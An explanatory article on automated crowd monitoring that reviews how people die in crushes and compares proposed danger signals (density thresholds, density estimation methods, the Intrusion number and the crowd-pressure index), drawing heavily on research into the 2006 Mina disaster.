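# What Should an Automated System Measure to Detect Danger in a Crowd?

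## How people die in crowds and what a monitoring system must predict

Automated crowd monitoring uses cameras, other sensors and software to track how many people are in a place and how they move, so that staff can step in before a gathering becomes dangerous. Most systems report density, the number of people per square metre, which is easy to picture and fairly easy to estimate from video. But density does not kill people directly. They die because pressure on their bodies stops them breathing, or because they fall and others fall on top of them. Researchers are still studying how closely density, or any other measurable quantity, is related to those two events.

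Fatal crowd accidents are rare in any one place, but worldwide they happen about once a month on average, with more than 4,500 deaths between 2010 and 2019, according to *How crowd accidents are reported in the news media* (Feliciani, Corbetta and colleagues, 2023). *The causes and prevention of crowd disasters* (Fruin, 1993) lists settings as varied as football grounds, pilgrimages, rock concerts, a state funeral, an air-raid shelter, a food handout and an escalator.

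### Compression and collapse

A person has to expand the chest to breathe in. Sustained force on the chest or abdomen prevents that, and the person suffocates even with the mouth and nose free. This is compressive asphyxia, which medical papers also call traumatic or mechanical asphyxia. It can leave little or no injury to the bones and organs of the chest and abdomen, as in the deaths of three men under a truck trailer, an overturned vehicle and a stone slab, described in *Accidental compression of the thoracic wall* (Voucharas, Vouchara and colleagues, 2024). The paper names overcrowding as another setting for the same kind of death.

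In a crowd the force comes from other people, or from people on one side and a wall or barrier on the other. In *A Crowd Disaster Study*, a medical editorial on the 2022 crush in Seoul's Itaewon district, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2024) write that victims often die upright and fall only when the pressure eases. The first person a monitoring system could register as a casualty may therefore have stopped breathing some time before.

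In a crowd collapse, one person's fall spreads to the people around them. *Inside a Life-Threatening Crowd* (Sieben and Seyfried, 2023) reconstructs how this happens from 136 police witness statements about the Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany, where 21 people died in 2010. In a tightly packed crowd, people partly hold each other up. When somebody goes down, often after fainting, a hole opens. The people around its edge are still being pushed from behind but have nothing in front of them, so they fall in too, and a pile of wedged bodies builds up. At the Love Parade, waves of movement running sideways through the crowd also threw people on top of each other. Those at the bottom of a pile mostly suffocate too, under the weight of the people above.

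Compression and collapse therefore contribute to each other. Pressure and heat make people faint, which can start a collapse. Someone who loses balance presses on their neighbours and may bring them down too.

There is broad agreement about how people die in crowds, but the evidence is thinner. Fruin attributes virtually all crowd deaths to compressive asphyxia rather than the trampling that newspapers report, but he relied on a review of major incidents and had no series of autopsies. Chang and colleagues complain that doctors perform few autopsies after crowd disasters and that authorities often withhold the results. The results that are released mostly support Fruin's view. Rediff's *Post-Mortem Reveals Asphyxia As Primary Cause In Kolkata Stampede* (2026) reports that, after a crush at a festival in Kolkata in October 2026, preliminary post-mortems identified chest compression as the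 likely cause of death for most of the 19 victims.

Researchers still disagree on whether crowd pressure alone can suffocate someone who stays standing. Fruin thought so, partly because rescuers at one concert found a line of bodies about nine metres from the nearest wall, which suggested pressure from both directions. Chang and colleagues agree, while Sieben and Seyfried list the question as unanswered. If most deaths follow falls, a monitoring system should predict loss of balance, but if many victims die standing, the danger can be greatest in a crowd that barely moves.

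### Why "stampede" and "panic" mislead

Rediff's headline uses the usual word, "stampede". Feliciani and colleagues analysed 372 press reports covering 188 accidents and found that "stampede" was more common than "panic", although "crowd crush" has become more common in recent years. Dictionaries tie a stampede to a sudden rush, so the word properly fits accidents in which people run or flee, but nobody can run in a packed crowd. Barr, Drury and colleagues (2023) object in *Beyond 'stampedes'* that the term lumps together flight from a threat, running towards a goal such as a stage, and crushes and collapses.

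Sieben and Seyfried use density and speed to distinguish a crowd rush from crowd shoving, their name for a crush. A rush has low or medium density and high speed, while shoving has very high density and low speed. Software tuned to detect sudden running would respond to a rush but could miss a crush. Developers can also mix up the two when collecting training footage, because a search for "stampede" will return both kinds of event.

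"Panic" misdescribes what people do as well as how fast they move. Barr and colleagues give three reasons why psychologists have dropped mass panic as a general explanation. First, it treats the crowd's behaviour as an overreaction, but there is no clear standard for a reasonable reaction in an emergency, when people have little information. Second, the theory predicts uncontrolled competition, which studies of real evacuations rarely find. Third, it implies that fear spreads by contagion through everyone present, but experiments and field studies show that emotions and behaviour tend to stop spreading at the boundaries between groups.

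The Love Parade witnesses mostly fit this account. They described intense fear but rejected the idea of mass panic, and they mentioned helping more often than any other behaviour. However, some also tried to reach the visible ways out at other people's expense. The systematic review *Preventive Measures and Crowd Management Strategies to Mitigate the Risk of Stampedes* still puts panic first in its list of causes, ahead of severe congestion and poor management.

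### From arrivals to injuries

A crush usually begins when more people arrive at a place than leave it. In *Crowd dynamics and auditorium management*, Fruin (1984) observed that disasters typically happen in short periods when demand exceeds what a door, stair or passage can carry and people keep pressing in. People at the back keep pressing because they cannot tell what is happening at the bottleneck, and the people there cannot push back against them. This can happen without any unusual behaviour. For example, an escalator keeps delivering passengers even when the landing is blocked, and in a later paper, Fruin counts escalator pile-ups as crowd incidents unrelated to the crowd's behaviour.

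As a crowd gathers, its density rises unevenly. People at the rear can still walk when those at the front cannot move. Researchers distinguish global density (the average over a whole area) from local density (the value around a single point) because the average can be moderate even when the front is packed.

Once people are packed closely enough to touch, they move differently. *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics*, a review of crowd models (Chatagnon, Tordeux and Chraibi, 2025), explains that people in looser crowds keep their distance and steer around each other, whereas movement in a dense crowd depends on physical forces and on each person's effort to stay upright. Published danger levels range from four or five people per square metre to about ten. The lower figure comes from an expert report, summarised in *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (Helbing and Mukerji, 2012), which associates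 that density with a high risk of stumbling.

Once people are in contact, a push or a lean passes from one body to the next, and the forces from many people can add up. Fruin describes shock waves that lift people off their feet and carry them three metres or more. Eventually, people lose their balance or become unable to breathe.

Each quantity that researchers have proposed as a danger signal corresponds to one part of this sequence. The balance of inflow and outflow applies to the beginning, and density to the packing that follows. Velocity variance and collective oscillation describe how people move once they are in contact. Velocity variance measures how much speed and direction differ within a small area or over a short time. It is high in crowd turbulence, the irregular and involuntary displacement of packed people in all directions. Some researchers combine it with local density into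 an index called crowd pressure, which is not a mechanical pressure. Collective oscillation is a more orderly motion in which hundreds of packed people move together in slow, roughly circular orbits. Contact force, the mechanical force between bodies or between a body and a barrier, is closest to the injury in the sequence.

| Quantity | Place in the sequence | Can a camera record it? |
|---|---|---|
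| Inflow and outflow | People accumulate | Yes, if cameras cover every way in and out |
| Local density | The crowd packs together | Yes, with more error as heads overlap |
| Velocity variance and crowd-pressure index | Forces move people irregularly | Yes, if software can follow small movements |
| Collective oscillation | Packed people sway together | Yes, from steady footage of a large group |
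| Contact force | Bodies press on bodies and barriers | No, it needs force or pressure sensors |
| Falls and stopped breathing | Injury | Seldom, and often late |

The last two rows are hard to fill from video. Sieben and Seyfried point out that the footage scientists use to study large crowds shows mostly heads, each only a few pixels across, while other people block the view of torsos, legs and feet. It is often impossible to tell from such footage why someone stumbled. Laboratory experiments have the same problem, although sensors on the body may help there.

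Fruin notes that when the front ranks of a crowd collapse, people behind them get the false impression that the crowd is moving forward. Software that tracks heads from above could misread this movement in the same way and record the start of a pile-up as an improvement in flow.

Signals from early in the sequence leave more time to act, but they predict injury less reliably because most build-ups of people disperse harmlessly. Contact force is a more reliable predictor, but by the time it reaches a harmful level, it may be too late to do much.

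### Targets, proxies and alarms

The *hazard* is the physical process that injures people. In a crowd, the hazards are falls and compression that stops people from breathing. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the hazard because the two usually rise together. The *target quantity* is the number that a monitoring system is trained, tuned or instructed to estimate, predict or keep low. In practice, it is nearly always a proxy.

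Suppose a camera hangs over a passage in a railway station, and software estimates the local density below it every second. If the estimate stays above a fixed *threshold* for half a minute, a light comes on in the control room. A *false alarm* is when the light comes on but nobody is in danger. If people get into danger and the light stays off, that is a *miss*. *Lead time* is the time between the warning and the first serious injury. If the operator lowers the threshold, there will be fewer misses and usually more lead time, but also more false alarms, and staff may begin to ignore the light.

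Early warning matters more in crushes than in many other emergencies. Fruin warns that victims of compressive asphyxia can recover only if resuscitation begins quickly, and that rescuers cannot reach people who have fallen inside a dense crowd. An alarm triggered by the first visible collapse may therefore be accurate but still come too late for the people underneath.

The designer of such a system chooses a target quantity at three points, and the choices can differ. The first is the *label*, the answer attached to each training example, which the model learns to reproduce. If annotators mark the position of every head, the model learns to find and count heads, and whether the people in the picture could move or breathe doesn't affect its training.

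Choosing the alarm rule is separate from measuring the crowd. The same head count can be used in a rule about density, how fast density is rising, or the difference in counts between two gates, and an accurate count does not make up for a badly chosen rule. A team can also base a rule on a quantity that isn't in the labels, such as velocity variance computed from the tracks of detected heads.

Some systems both warn of danger and steer people by closing gates, changing signs or recommending routes. To steer people, a system needs an objective, a number to raise or lower, so the chosen measure affects the crowd as well as describing it. Fruin's 1984 article recommends metering, which means holding people back before a known bottleneck, but warns that this creates another crowd of people waiting. If the objective included only the density at the bottleneck, the system would appear to succeed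 even as the waiting crowd grew. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was chosen to represent once it is optimised.

### Telling a dangerous dense crowd from an ordinary one

Large, dense gatherings are common, and only a small fraction of them lead to accidents. Chatagnon, Tordeux and Chraibi consider it an open question how to identify when the risk to people in a dense crowd becomes critical. They add that the triggers of many past accidents remain unclear, which makes it hard to distinguish a life-threatening crowd from a merely uncomfortable one.

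Deadly gatherings are rare, which is enough to make them hard to predict without many false alarms. In a hypothetical but plausible case where one dense gathering in 10,000 becomes deadly, a system that detected every deadly one and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. To raise fewer, it would need a signal that distinguishes deadly dense gatherings from other dense gatherings. A density estimate may help little with this, even if it reliably distinguishes a full square from an empty one.

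Feliciani and colleagues note that fatal accidents can occur at densities below the usual danger level, and that the detailed mechanism tends to differ from one accident to the next. Chang and colleagues infer that forces lower than the standard estimates can kill, because a disproportionate number of those who died at Itaewon were women and people of smaller stature. Even a perfect measurement of force would therefore not give one threshold that suits everyone in a crowd.

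Chang and colleagues call for research on how local density relates to near misses as well as to deaths. Near misses are presumably far more common than disasters and would give designers more to learn from, but somebody has to recognise and record them. Otherwise, every crowd that dispersed without casualties will be labelled safe in the training data, even if one more fall might have started a collapse.

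## Density: how many people per square metre is dangerous

Cities such as Seoul set their crowd alarm levels in people per square metre because a crush can happen only when bodies are in contact. *Static and Dynamic Crowd Densities at Major Public Events* (Oberhagemann, 2012) describes what happens as a square metre fills up. With two people in it, one can fall without affecting the other. With five, people can still absorb a push by stepping, swerving or leaning into it. With six, their neighbours' legs block that step, so they pass the push on.

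A crush almost always requires high local density. Keith Still, a crowd scientist and frequent expert witness, says in RICS's *Crowd control making large venues safer* that significant incidents are always a density-related problem. There are exceptions, because a fall on a staircase or an escalator can start a fatal pile-up in a looser crowd. High density does not always lead to a crush, however. The crowd that packs a square in Pamplona for the opening of the San Fermín festival normally disperses safely.

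Density also affects how quickly a crowd can clear. Engineers write the flow per metre of width, Q, as density times average speed, or Q = ρV. Johansson, Helbing and colleagues (2008), in *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety*, reproduce a common curve for the speed, fitted by the Swiss engineer Ulrich Weidmann:

V(ρ) = 1.34 × {1 − exp[−1.913 × (1/ρ − 1/5.4)]} metres per second

On this curve, flow peaks at about 1.2 people per metre per second when the density is just under two people per square metre. At four people per square metre, flow is half as high. Beyond the peak, fewer people get through as the crowd gets denser, so if arrivals continue at the same rate, the density rises further. Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen (2007), in *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, found such a drop in video of pilgrims at Mina, near Mecca. Where local density exceeded six people per square metre, local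 flow fell by a factor of three or more, and fewer people left the area than entered it.

Density is also easy to explain. Fruin graded pedestrian spaces by the floor area available to each person, a scheme he called level of service. In a 2012 note to his doctoral thesis, *Crowd dynamics*, Still writes that venue operators find this scheme hard to understand and that people per square metre is easier to visualise. His web page *Static crowd density (general)* has pictures of known densities that control-room staff can compare with their screens. He also warns there that a low camera can make a crowd look denser than it is.

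### Where the thresholds come from

The figure of seven people per square metre comes from Fruin, who wrote in 1993 that a crowd at about this density "becomes almost a fluid mass". He derived it in a 1984 article from his estimate that a human body covers about 1.5 square feet (0.14 m²) of floor, which gives 7.2 people per square metre. He reasoned that at this density people can no longer control their own movement, and shock waves travel through the crowd. He knew about the shock waves from analysing more than a dozen serious incidents, including the 1979 concert crush in Cincinnati, but he calculated the figure from body size, not from densities measured in those crowds.

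Fruin also thought danger could begin at densities lower than seven people per square metre. The same article puts involuntary touching at about 3 square feet per person (3.6 people per square metre) and says that dangerous forces may begin to develop at less than 2 square feet per person (more than 5.4 people per square metre). Fruin's figure of seven describes a crowd that is already out of control, so it does not support setting an alarm at that density.

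The figure of six comes from Oberhagemann's examination of photographs of German events. He found that people who stood close together by choice never exceeded five or six per square metre, and at most events they stayed below four. Higher densities occurred only under outside pressure, as at a railway station during the Love Parade in Dortmund, where he reports 6.2. Six is therefore about the highest density that people accept by choice. His argument about blocked steps also applies at roughly this density.

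There are two separate reasons for a limit of four people per square metre. The first is the risk of stumbling already mentioned, which is described in Still's expert report in *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* and is greatest on uneven ground. The second is that the densest spots in a crowd are usually about twice as dense as the average, so an average of four implies about eight somewhere. Johansson and colleagues recommend keeping the average below four for this second reason.

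Regulators often choose lower limits so that crowds can evacuate safely. Germany plans for two people per square metre at events but permits eight in the standing area of a bus, a figure that Oberhagemann considers scientifically unjustifiable.

| People per m² | Source | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | German rules, in Oberhagemann; UK event guidance, in *Static crowd density (general)* | Planning limit for events |
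| 4 | UK guidance, in *Static crowd density (general)* | Limit for a moving queue |
| 4–5 | Still, in *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* | Congestion builds quickly and people may stumble |
| 4.7 | UK sports-ground guide, in *Static crowd density (general)* | Limit for standing spectators |
| 5 | Still, in *Static crowd density (general)* | Upper limit for standing areas |
| 5.4 | Fruin | Dangerous forces may begin |
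| 6 | Oberhagemann | People cannot absorb a push |
| 7 | Fruin | The crowd moves almost like a fluid |

Advice for the public usually leaves out these distinctions. The Guardian's *Risk of accidents in a moving crowd* (2022) calls moving crowds safe up to four people per square metre and fluid-like at about six. WA Health's *Events Guidelines* (2022) state that at densities above six, people often lose control and fall or are lifted off the ground. A crowd researcher in KQED's *8 tips to follow if you're trapped in a crushing crowd* says anything below five is fine. These figures are similar, but they are not fully independent, because they partly reflect the same few arguments about body size and balance. Neither Fruin nor Oberhagemann obtained a threshold by comparing densities at fatal gatherings with those at similar gatherings where nobody died.

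### Standing crowds, moving crowds and the ground

Walking people need room for their steps, so a moving crowd becomes congested at densities that a standing audience would find comfortable. At a funfair in Crange, Germany, Oberhagemann saw at most 2.5 people per square metre in the moving crowd, even when it moved very slowly. He places the first stage of congestion at about two people per square metre, when everyone has to walk at the same speed and people begin to sway from side to side. Between two and three, a minor disturbance, such as three people cutting across the stream, can briefly stop it.

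This conflicts with the Guardian's limit of four people per square metre for moving crowds, which is well above any density Oberhagemann saw at the funfair. It also seems to conflict with the video from Mina, where the average speed did not fall to zero even at local densities of ten. The results differ partly because of how the researchers measured density and the size of the people, but also because of why the crowds were moving. Visitors to a funfair can stop or turn back more easily than pilgrims with thousands of people behind them.

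People in the same crowd can walk at different speeds even when the density is the same. Steffen and Seyfried (2009), in *Methods for measuring pedestrian density, flow, speed and direction with minimal scatter*, followed people through a bottleneck and found that the relationship between speed and personal space was different in front of the bottleneck than inside it. They concluded that walking speed depends more on whether people expect to enter or leave a crowded area than on the space they have at that moment. The same density reading therefore means something different just before a bottleneck than just after it.

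The safe density also depends on the ground. Oberhagemann considers even two people per square metre potentially too many in rain or on a slippery surface, and he would lower the permitted density wherever people could trip. The limit should also be lower on slopes, where a downhill push is harder to recover from. A threshold set for a level concrete terrace may therefore be too high for a wet, sloping field.

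### Three ways to compute density

*Global density*, the number of people N divided by an area A, is simple to calculate from any reliable head count. But it depends heavily on where the operator draws the boundary. If the area includes empty space behind the crowd, the density falls even though nobody has moved.

Counting heads in a much smaller area avoids this problem but makes the measured density fluctuate sharply. In a one-metre square, one person stepping over the line changes the density by one person per square metre. In an experiment by Steffen and Seyfried, density measured this way averaged about four people per square metre, but it repeatedly changed by about 30% and back within a second, with a standard deviation of 0.88. Ordinary movement would have repeatedly set off an alarm with a threshold of five.

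Steffen and Seyfried trace the problem to the idea of density, which comes from the physics of fluids. The measuring area has to be large enough that individual particles don't matter and small enough that conditions inside it are uniform. A fluid easily meets both requirements because its particles are tiny, but in a crowd they conflict. They conclude that no single definition of density is right, and that some are more useful than others for a given purpose.

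*Gaussian-weighted local density* replaces the hard boundary with a gradual one. Every person counts, but those further from the measuring point count for less. For a point in the crowd, with dⱼ as the distance to person j, Johansson and colleagues use

ρ = (1/πR²) × Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/R²)

The radius R determines how quickly a person's weight falls with distance. With R = 1 m, a person standing at the point adds 0.32 people per square metre, a person one metre away adds 0.12, and a person two metres away adds less than 0.01. In an evenly spread crowd, about 63% of the total comes from people within R. A larger R gives a smoother result but lowers the peaks, and as R grows very large, the result approaches the ordinary average. Any threshold based on this measure therefore depends on R, so a limit of six people per square metre with R = 1 m is not equivalent to a limit of six with R = 2 m.

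A small R causes a different problem if the software calculates the density at each person's own position, because it always counts that person. With R = 0.5 m, somebody standing alone in a field would have a local density of 1.3 people per square metre. Mullick, Appert-Rolland and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Bias in Pedestrian Density Estimation*, show this bias in data from volunteers who crossed a sports hall in two groups. As the grid cell or the smoothing width shrank, the calculated density along a walker's path rose without limit. Leaving the walker out of the count does not help in a small grid cell, because the result drops to zero. Averaging over time reduces the fluctuations but not the bias.

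*Voronoi density* does not require a radius. The software divides the floor into cells, one for each person, so that every point belongs to the person nearest to it. The local density is one divided by the area of the cell, so a person with a cell of a quarter of a square metre has a local density of four people per square metre. In Steffen and Seyfried's experiment, this method cut the standard deviation from 0.88 to 0.23 without losing detail in space or time.

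Voronoi density is unreliable at the edge of a group. A person there has no neighbour on one side, so their cell can extend to infinity and their measured density becomes zero. Steffen and Seyfried limited each cell to 2 m², which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Mullick and colleagues describe a walker whose measured density suddenly dropped to zero on reaching the outside of the group, although people were still close by on the other side. Their correction uses only the part of the cell that faces the group and scales the result by the angle this part covers. Few people in a large crowd stand at an open edge, so the correction matters most for small groups.

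Both methods require people's positions. At Mina, umbrellas hid some pilgrims from the camera, which made the crowd around them look sparser than it was. Simulations by Johansson and colleagues showed that the density was still too low after discarding the lower half of the local readings, so they discarded the lowest 95% when analysing local speed and flow. An automated system that has to cover a whole site cannot discard most of its readings.

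In laboratory experiments, the choice of method usually matters less. *Empirical characteristics of different types of pedestrian streams* (2012) cites comparisons that found only minor differences between methods in the relationship between flow and density, although only the Voronoi method resolved its fine structure. Those comparisons cover people walking through corridors at the densities reached in the experiments. The methods can differ much more when part of a crowd is packed against a wall.

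### One crowd, five densities

Suppose 400 people stand in a square of 10 m by 10 m. The global density is four people per square metre, which many guidelines would accept for a standing crowd. But 90 of them are in a strip one metre deep along one wall. The density is nine people per square metre in that strip and 3.4 in the rest of the square.

| Method | People per m² |
|---|---|
| Global density of the whole square | 4.0 |
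| Head count in the strip | 9.0 |
| Gaussian density in the middle of the strip, R = 1 m | 5.5 |
| Gaussian density in the middle of the strip, R = 2 m | 3.7 |
| Head count in the strip, without the 15 cm nearest the wall | 10.6 |

The Gaussian figures assume that people are evenly spread within each part. With R = 1 m, the result is far below nine because about a quarter of the weight falls on the looser crowd in front of the strip and another quarter falls behind the wall, where nobody can stand. If the software ignored the space behind the wall, the result would rise to about 7.2, still well short of nine. With R = 2 m, the result is lower than the global average, so the most dangerous place in the square would look slightly safer than the square as a whole.

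Johansson and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring only the central part of their video. Operators of a monitoring system cannot do the same, because they most need to watch the edges. The researcher interviewed by KQED says most injuries and deaths in crowd disasters happen along solid obstacles.

The last row of the table shows that even a density based on a plain head count depends on a convention. People keep some distance from walls, so some engineers subtract a margin along the wall from the area. Steffen and Seyfried mention a proposal of 15 cm for stairs but note that the right distance depends on the wall's roughness and may differ on level floors. In a strip one metre deep, this choice adds 1.6 people per square metre to the calculated density.

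The densest spot in a crowd is normally about twice as dense as the average, a rule of thumb that Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen found at Mina using R = 1 m. An organiser who knows only the number of tickets and the size of the site can use it to estimate the likely peak. It is less useful for triggering an alarm, because it gives no location and the actual ratio will be highest when people crowd towards one side, which is when the average is most misleading. Oberhagemann found local densities from under 0.5 to between five and six people per square metre at German events whose overall average was below two.

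### Correcting for body size

Weidmann's speed curve reaches zero at 5.4 people per square metre, but the pilgrims at Mina were still moving at a density of ten. Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen attribute much of this difference to body size. When they multiplied the Mina densities by 0.7, the pilgrims' speeds became compatible with Weidmann's curve. With this factor, ten people per square metre at Mina correspond to seven in the population Weidmann's curve is based on. Data from a Japanese study needed a factor of 0.6.

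In their 2008 paper, Johansson and colleagues fitted each data set with its own maximum density and its own walking speed in an empty space, then expressed the measured densities and speeds as fractions of those values. The fitted maximum density ranged from 5.55 people per square metre in a German study to 10.79 at Mina. An alarm fixed at six people per square metre would never sound in the German setting, because six is above the maximum there. At Mina, six is only 56% of the maximum, so the same alarm might sound all day.

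After this rescaling, the relationships between speed and density agreed reasonably well, but those between flow and density still differed in very dense crowds. The agreement is also weaker evidence about body size than it seems, because adjusting two values for each data set will bring many curves together, whatever made them differ. Johansson and colleagues themselves note that pilgrims walk slowly because they move in large groups that include many older people, and that walking speeds and the distance people customarily keep from each other vary between countries.

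Another option is to measure the share of the floor that bodies cover. *Experimental study of pedestrian flow through a T-junction* (2012) mentions a dimensionless density from the Soviet researchers Predtechenskii and Milinskii that accounts for different body sizes. Johansson and colleagues see three difficulties with using floor coverage: density can keep changing after bodies cover the whole floor, measuring coverage requires a camera directly overhead, and body size does not account for cultural differences in spacing and speed.

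Oberhagemann instead converts people into standard persons, each 1.80 m tall and weighing 75 kg, in proportion to their skin area. Eight Japanese students per square metre count as 6.4 standard persons, which is close to his threshold of six. The crowds in two photographs, both with four people per square metre, count as 4.3 and 4.9 standard persons.

These corrections make densities easier to compare by adjusting for how tightly people fit together, but they don't adjust for how much pressure people can survive. A crowd of small people gets a lower corrected density, and so a later alarm. Chang and colleagues inferred from the Itaewon deaths that smaller people may suffocate under weaker forces. If so, the correction would delay the warning for the people who need it soonest.

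### Is local density enough?

Researchers who have worked on the same data have given different answers about how well local density indicates danger. Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen wrote in 2007 that it is not enough to identify critical times and places precisely. In *Saving Human Lives* (2014), Helbing, Brockmann and colleagues, including Johansson, called the local density level "the most accurate indicator of danger".

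The earlier view came from trying to find the danger within a crowd that was already packed. In the video from Mina, density was high almost everywhere at certain times, so a density map did not show where the accident would begin. Johansson and colleagues add the practical objection that an alarm based on a critical global density could continue for many hours during the pilgrimage, and security staff cannot be everywhere at once. They preferred the crowd-pressure index.

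The 2014 review advises organisers who may have no monitoring system. It compares density with signs that appear too late, such as people falling or calling for help. It reports that stop-and-go waves tend to emerge above two to four people per square metre, and crowd turbulence is likely above four to seven, depending on the average body diameter. Because local density is hard to measure without equipment, the review suggests watching instead for signs such as more frequent involuntary contact between neighbours or people climbing fences to get out.

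The two positions are easier to reconcile if they are read as answers to different questions. Density can help an organiser decide in advance which parts of a site need attention, but it is much less useful for predicting which part of a packed area will become dangerous in the next ten minutes. Even so, the word "accurate" is hard to defend. The review does not compare density with velocity variance in that passage, and its threshold for turbulence ranges from four to seven people per square metre, so a crowd at five could be above or below it.

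The 2007 paper's conclusion rests mainly on one disaster. Density may not have identified the critical spot there because the whole recorded area was so full. In a square with one packed corner, like the one described above, a good map of local density would show the critical spot.

### Measuring distances instead

One problem is that density measures how much floor space people have, not the distance between them. Cordes, Schadschneider and Nicolas (2024), in *Dimensionless Numbers Reveal Distinct Regimes in the Structure and Dynamics*, give the example of two people in a large, otherwise empty room. Even if they stand right up against each other, the Voronoi density of both remains very low.

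Their alternative, the *Intrusion number*, adds up how far each neighbour intrudes on a person's space. For person i, with rᵢⱼ as the distance in metres between the centres of i and j, it is

Inᵢ = Σⱼ [(0.8 − 0.2)/(rᵢⱼ − 0.2)]²

The 0.8 m is the radius of personal space, and the 0.2 m represents the diameter of a body. The sum covers everyone within 2.4 m. The crowd's Intrusion number is the average of this sum over all people and over time. A neighbour at 0.8 m adds 1, one at 0.5 m adds 4, and one at 0.3 m adds 36. The number therefore rises much more steeply than density as people come into contact.

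This makes it sensitive to uneven crowding. Cordes and colleagues calculated it for laboratory experiments and outdoor recordings. People crossing each other's paths or pushing towards a bottleneck had a higher Intrusion number than a waiting crowd, although their global density was lower. They were tightly packed in patches, while the waiting crowd had spread out evenly. In the crossing experiments, the organisers stopped the two runs with the highest intrusion early because they feared participants would get hurt. This is slight evidence that the number rises with danger, although density was presumably high in those runs too.

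Cordes and colleagues designed the Intrusion number to sort crowds into types for modelling, and their data include no fatal accident. They also use the same body diameter for everyone, so the problem of body size remains. The number rises steeply near contact, which makes it hard for an automated system to measure accurately. At Mina, one pixel of video covered 4 cm. If software misjudged a neighbour's distance of 0.30 m by one pixel, that neighbour would add 18 or 100 to the number instead of 36. The number is most sensitive to measurement error in packed crowds, where heads are hardest to locate.

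## Velocity variance and the crowd-pressure index

Velocity variance measures how much people's velocities differ, whereas density and the Intrusion number describe where people are at one moment. If everyone in a passage walks in the same direction at the same speed, the variance is zero, however closely they follow each other. In a packed crowd, a high variance usually means that people are being pushed around by the bodies next to them.

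The crowd-pressure index is crowd density multiplied by velocity variance. Most of the evidence for it comes from video of one disaster, at Mina on 12 January 2006.

### The disaster at Mina

During the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage, as many as three million pilgrims came to the Jamarat Bridge at Mina within 24 hours to throw stones at pillars in a ritual. On the day of the disaster, about two thirds of them came within seven hours. More than 300 died, according to Physics World's *"Crowd turbulence" has deadly consequences*.

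Pilgrims arriving from different directions merged at the entrance to the bridge, which had the effect of a bottleneck. This happened even though the entrance was 44 metres wide, the ground in front of it was flat and practically open, and few people were walking against the stream.

A camera on a 35-metre pole filmed an area of 27.7 by 22.5 metres in front of the entrance. For *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, Helbing and colleagues analysed 45 minutes of this video, from 11:45 to 12:30, using only the central 20 by 14 metres to avoid errors at the edges of the picture. Commercial tracking software could not follow so many people at once, so the team wrote its own. It searched each frame for round shapes the size of a head, checked them with a neural network, and compared their positions in successive frames to get each person's velocity. At eight frames per second, this produced more than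 30 million pairs of position and velocity. That is about 1,400 people per frame, or five per square metre.

When the researchers played the video at ten times normal speed, they saw two sudden changes. The pilgrims moved forward smoothly until 11:53. Then stop-and-go waves, in which people alternately halted and moved, began travelling backwards through the crowd. The waves continued for more than 20 minutes, and Johansson and colleagues report that they travelled more than 30 metres.

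Similar waves form on motorways because drivers take time to adjust their speed. But a pedestrian can speed up or slow down within about half a second, so Helbing and colleagues suggest that waves in crowds form because people compete for gaps. When somebody steps forward, several people behind want the same space, and they hold each other up until one takes it and leaves a new gap further back. A model based on this idea predicts waves once more people arrive than can leave. At Mina, the waves began when the average flow dropped below 0.8 people per second per metre of width.

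At 12:19, the waves turned into crowd turbulence. Some people stumbled, and those behind, unable to stop, trampled them. The people on the ground then became obstacles for others, and the area of fallen people grew.

The word "turbulence" comes from fluid physics, but Helbing and colleagues found no large eddies in the crowd and call the similarity limited. They find earthquakes a closer comparison. Packed bodies hold each other in place while stress builds, until the crowd breaks into clusters that slip suddenly. The distances people moved between one stop and the next followed a power law with an exponent of about 2, so a displacement of four metres was roughly a quarter as common as one of two metres. Very large displacements were rare but not negligible. Researchers have since found that packed crowds can also move periodically.

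*Crowd turbulence* (Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen, 2007), a companion paper on the same disaster, gives slightly different times, with the first warning signs at 12:16, their peak at 12:27 and the start of the accident at 12:28. It also reports that successive stop-and-go waves were about 45 seconds apart and that turbulence displaced people, sometimes by 12 metres or more. Its warning signs are the average displacement between stops and the standard deviation of speeds, both in relative terms, and it smooths local density over a radius of about 1.4 metres instead of one. The choice of measure can therefore shift the first warning by three minutes, even with the same video.

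### From velocities to an index

The calculation starts with the velocity vⱼ of each person, which has a direction as well as a speed. The software then averages the velocities of people near a point, with the same weights as in the Gaussian local density described earlier:

V = Σⱼ vⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/R²) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/R²)

Here dⱼ is the distance from the point to person j, and R is the smoothing radius. The next step is to measure how much V varies. The software subtracts the average velocity V̄, squares the length of the difference, and averages the squares:

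Var(V) = ⟨|V − V̄|²⟩

Finally, it multiplies the variance by the density ρ:

P = ρ × Var(V)

Density is in people per square metre and variance in square metres per second squared, so the square metres cancel and the index has the unit 1/s².

For example, suppose there are eight people per square metre, and people in half the area move forward at 5 cm/s while those in the other half move at 15 cm/s. The average velocity is 10 cm/s, and each person's velocity differs from it by 5 cm/s, or 0.05 m/s. The variance is 0.05², or 0.0025 m²/s², and the index is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02/s².

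This is the value at which turbulence began at Mina. It corresponds to a very small spread of velocities, partly because the smoothing has removed much of the movement. If two neighbours are jolted in opposite directions, their velocities largely cancel in V.

The average in the formula can be taken over different sets of velocities, and Helbing and colleagues used two versions. To map the dangerous places, they compared the velocity at each point with the average at that point over all 45 minutes. To find the dangerous times, they compared the velocities at all points at one moment with the average over the whole area at that moment. The threshold of 0.02/s² comes from the second version, so it applies to that whole area, which is 280 square metres.

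Other researchers have applied it to much smaller areas. *The Impact of Position Errors on Crowd Simulation* (2018) calculates the variance within a circle of radius R and treats 0.02/s² as the start of turbulence and 0.04/s² as the start of a stampede. It cites the Mina study for both values, but the text of that study gives no threshold of 0.04/s². The Mina study reports only that the accident began when the index peaked, so the higher value presumably comes from the peak of the curve.

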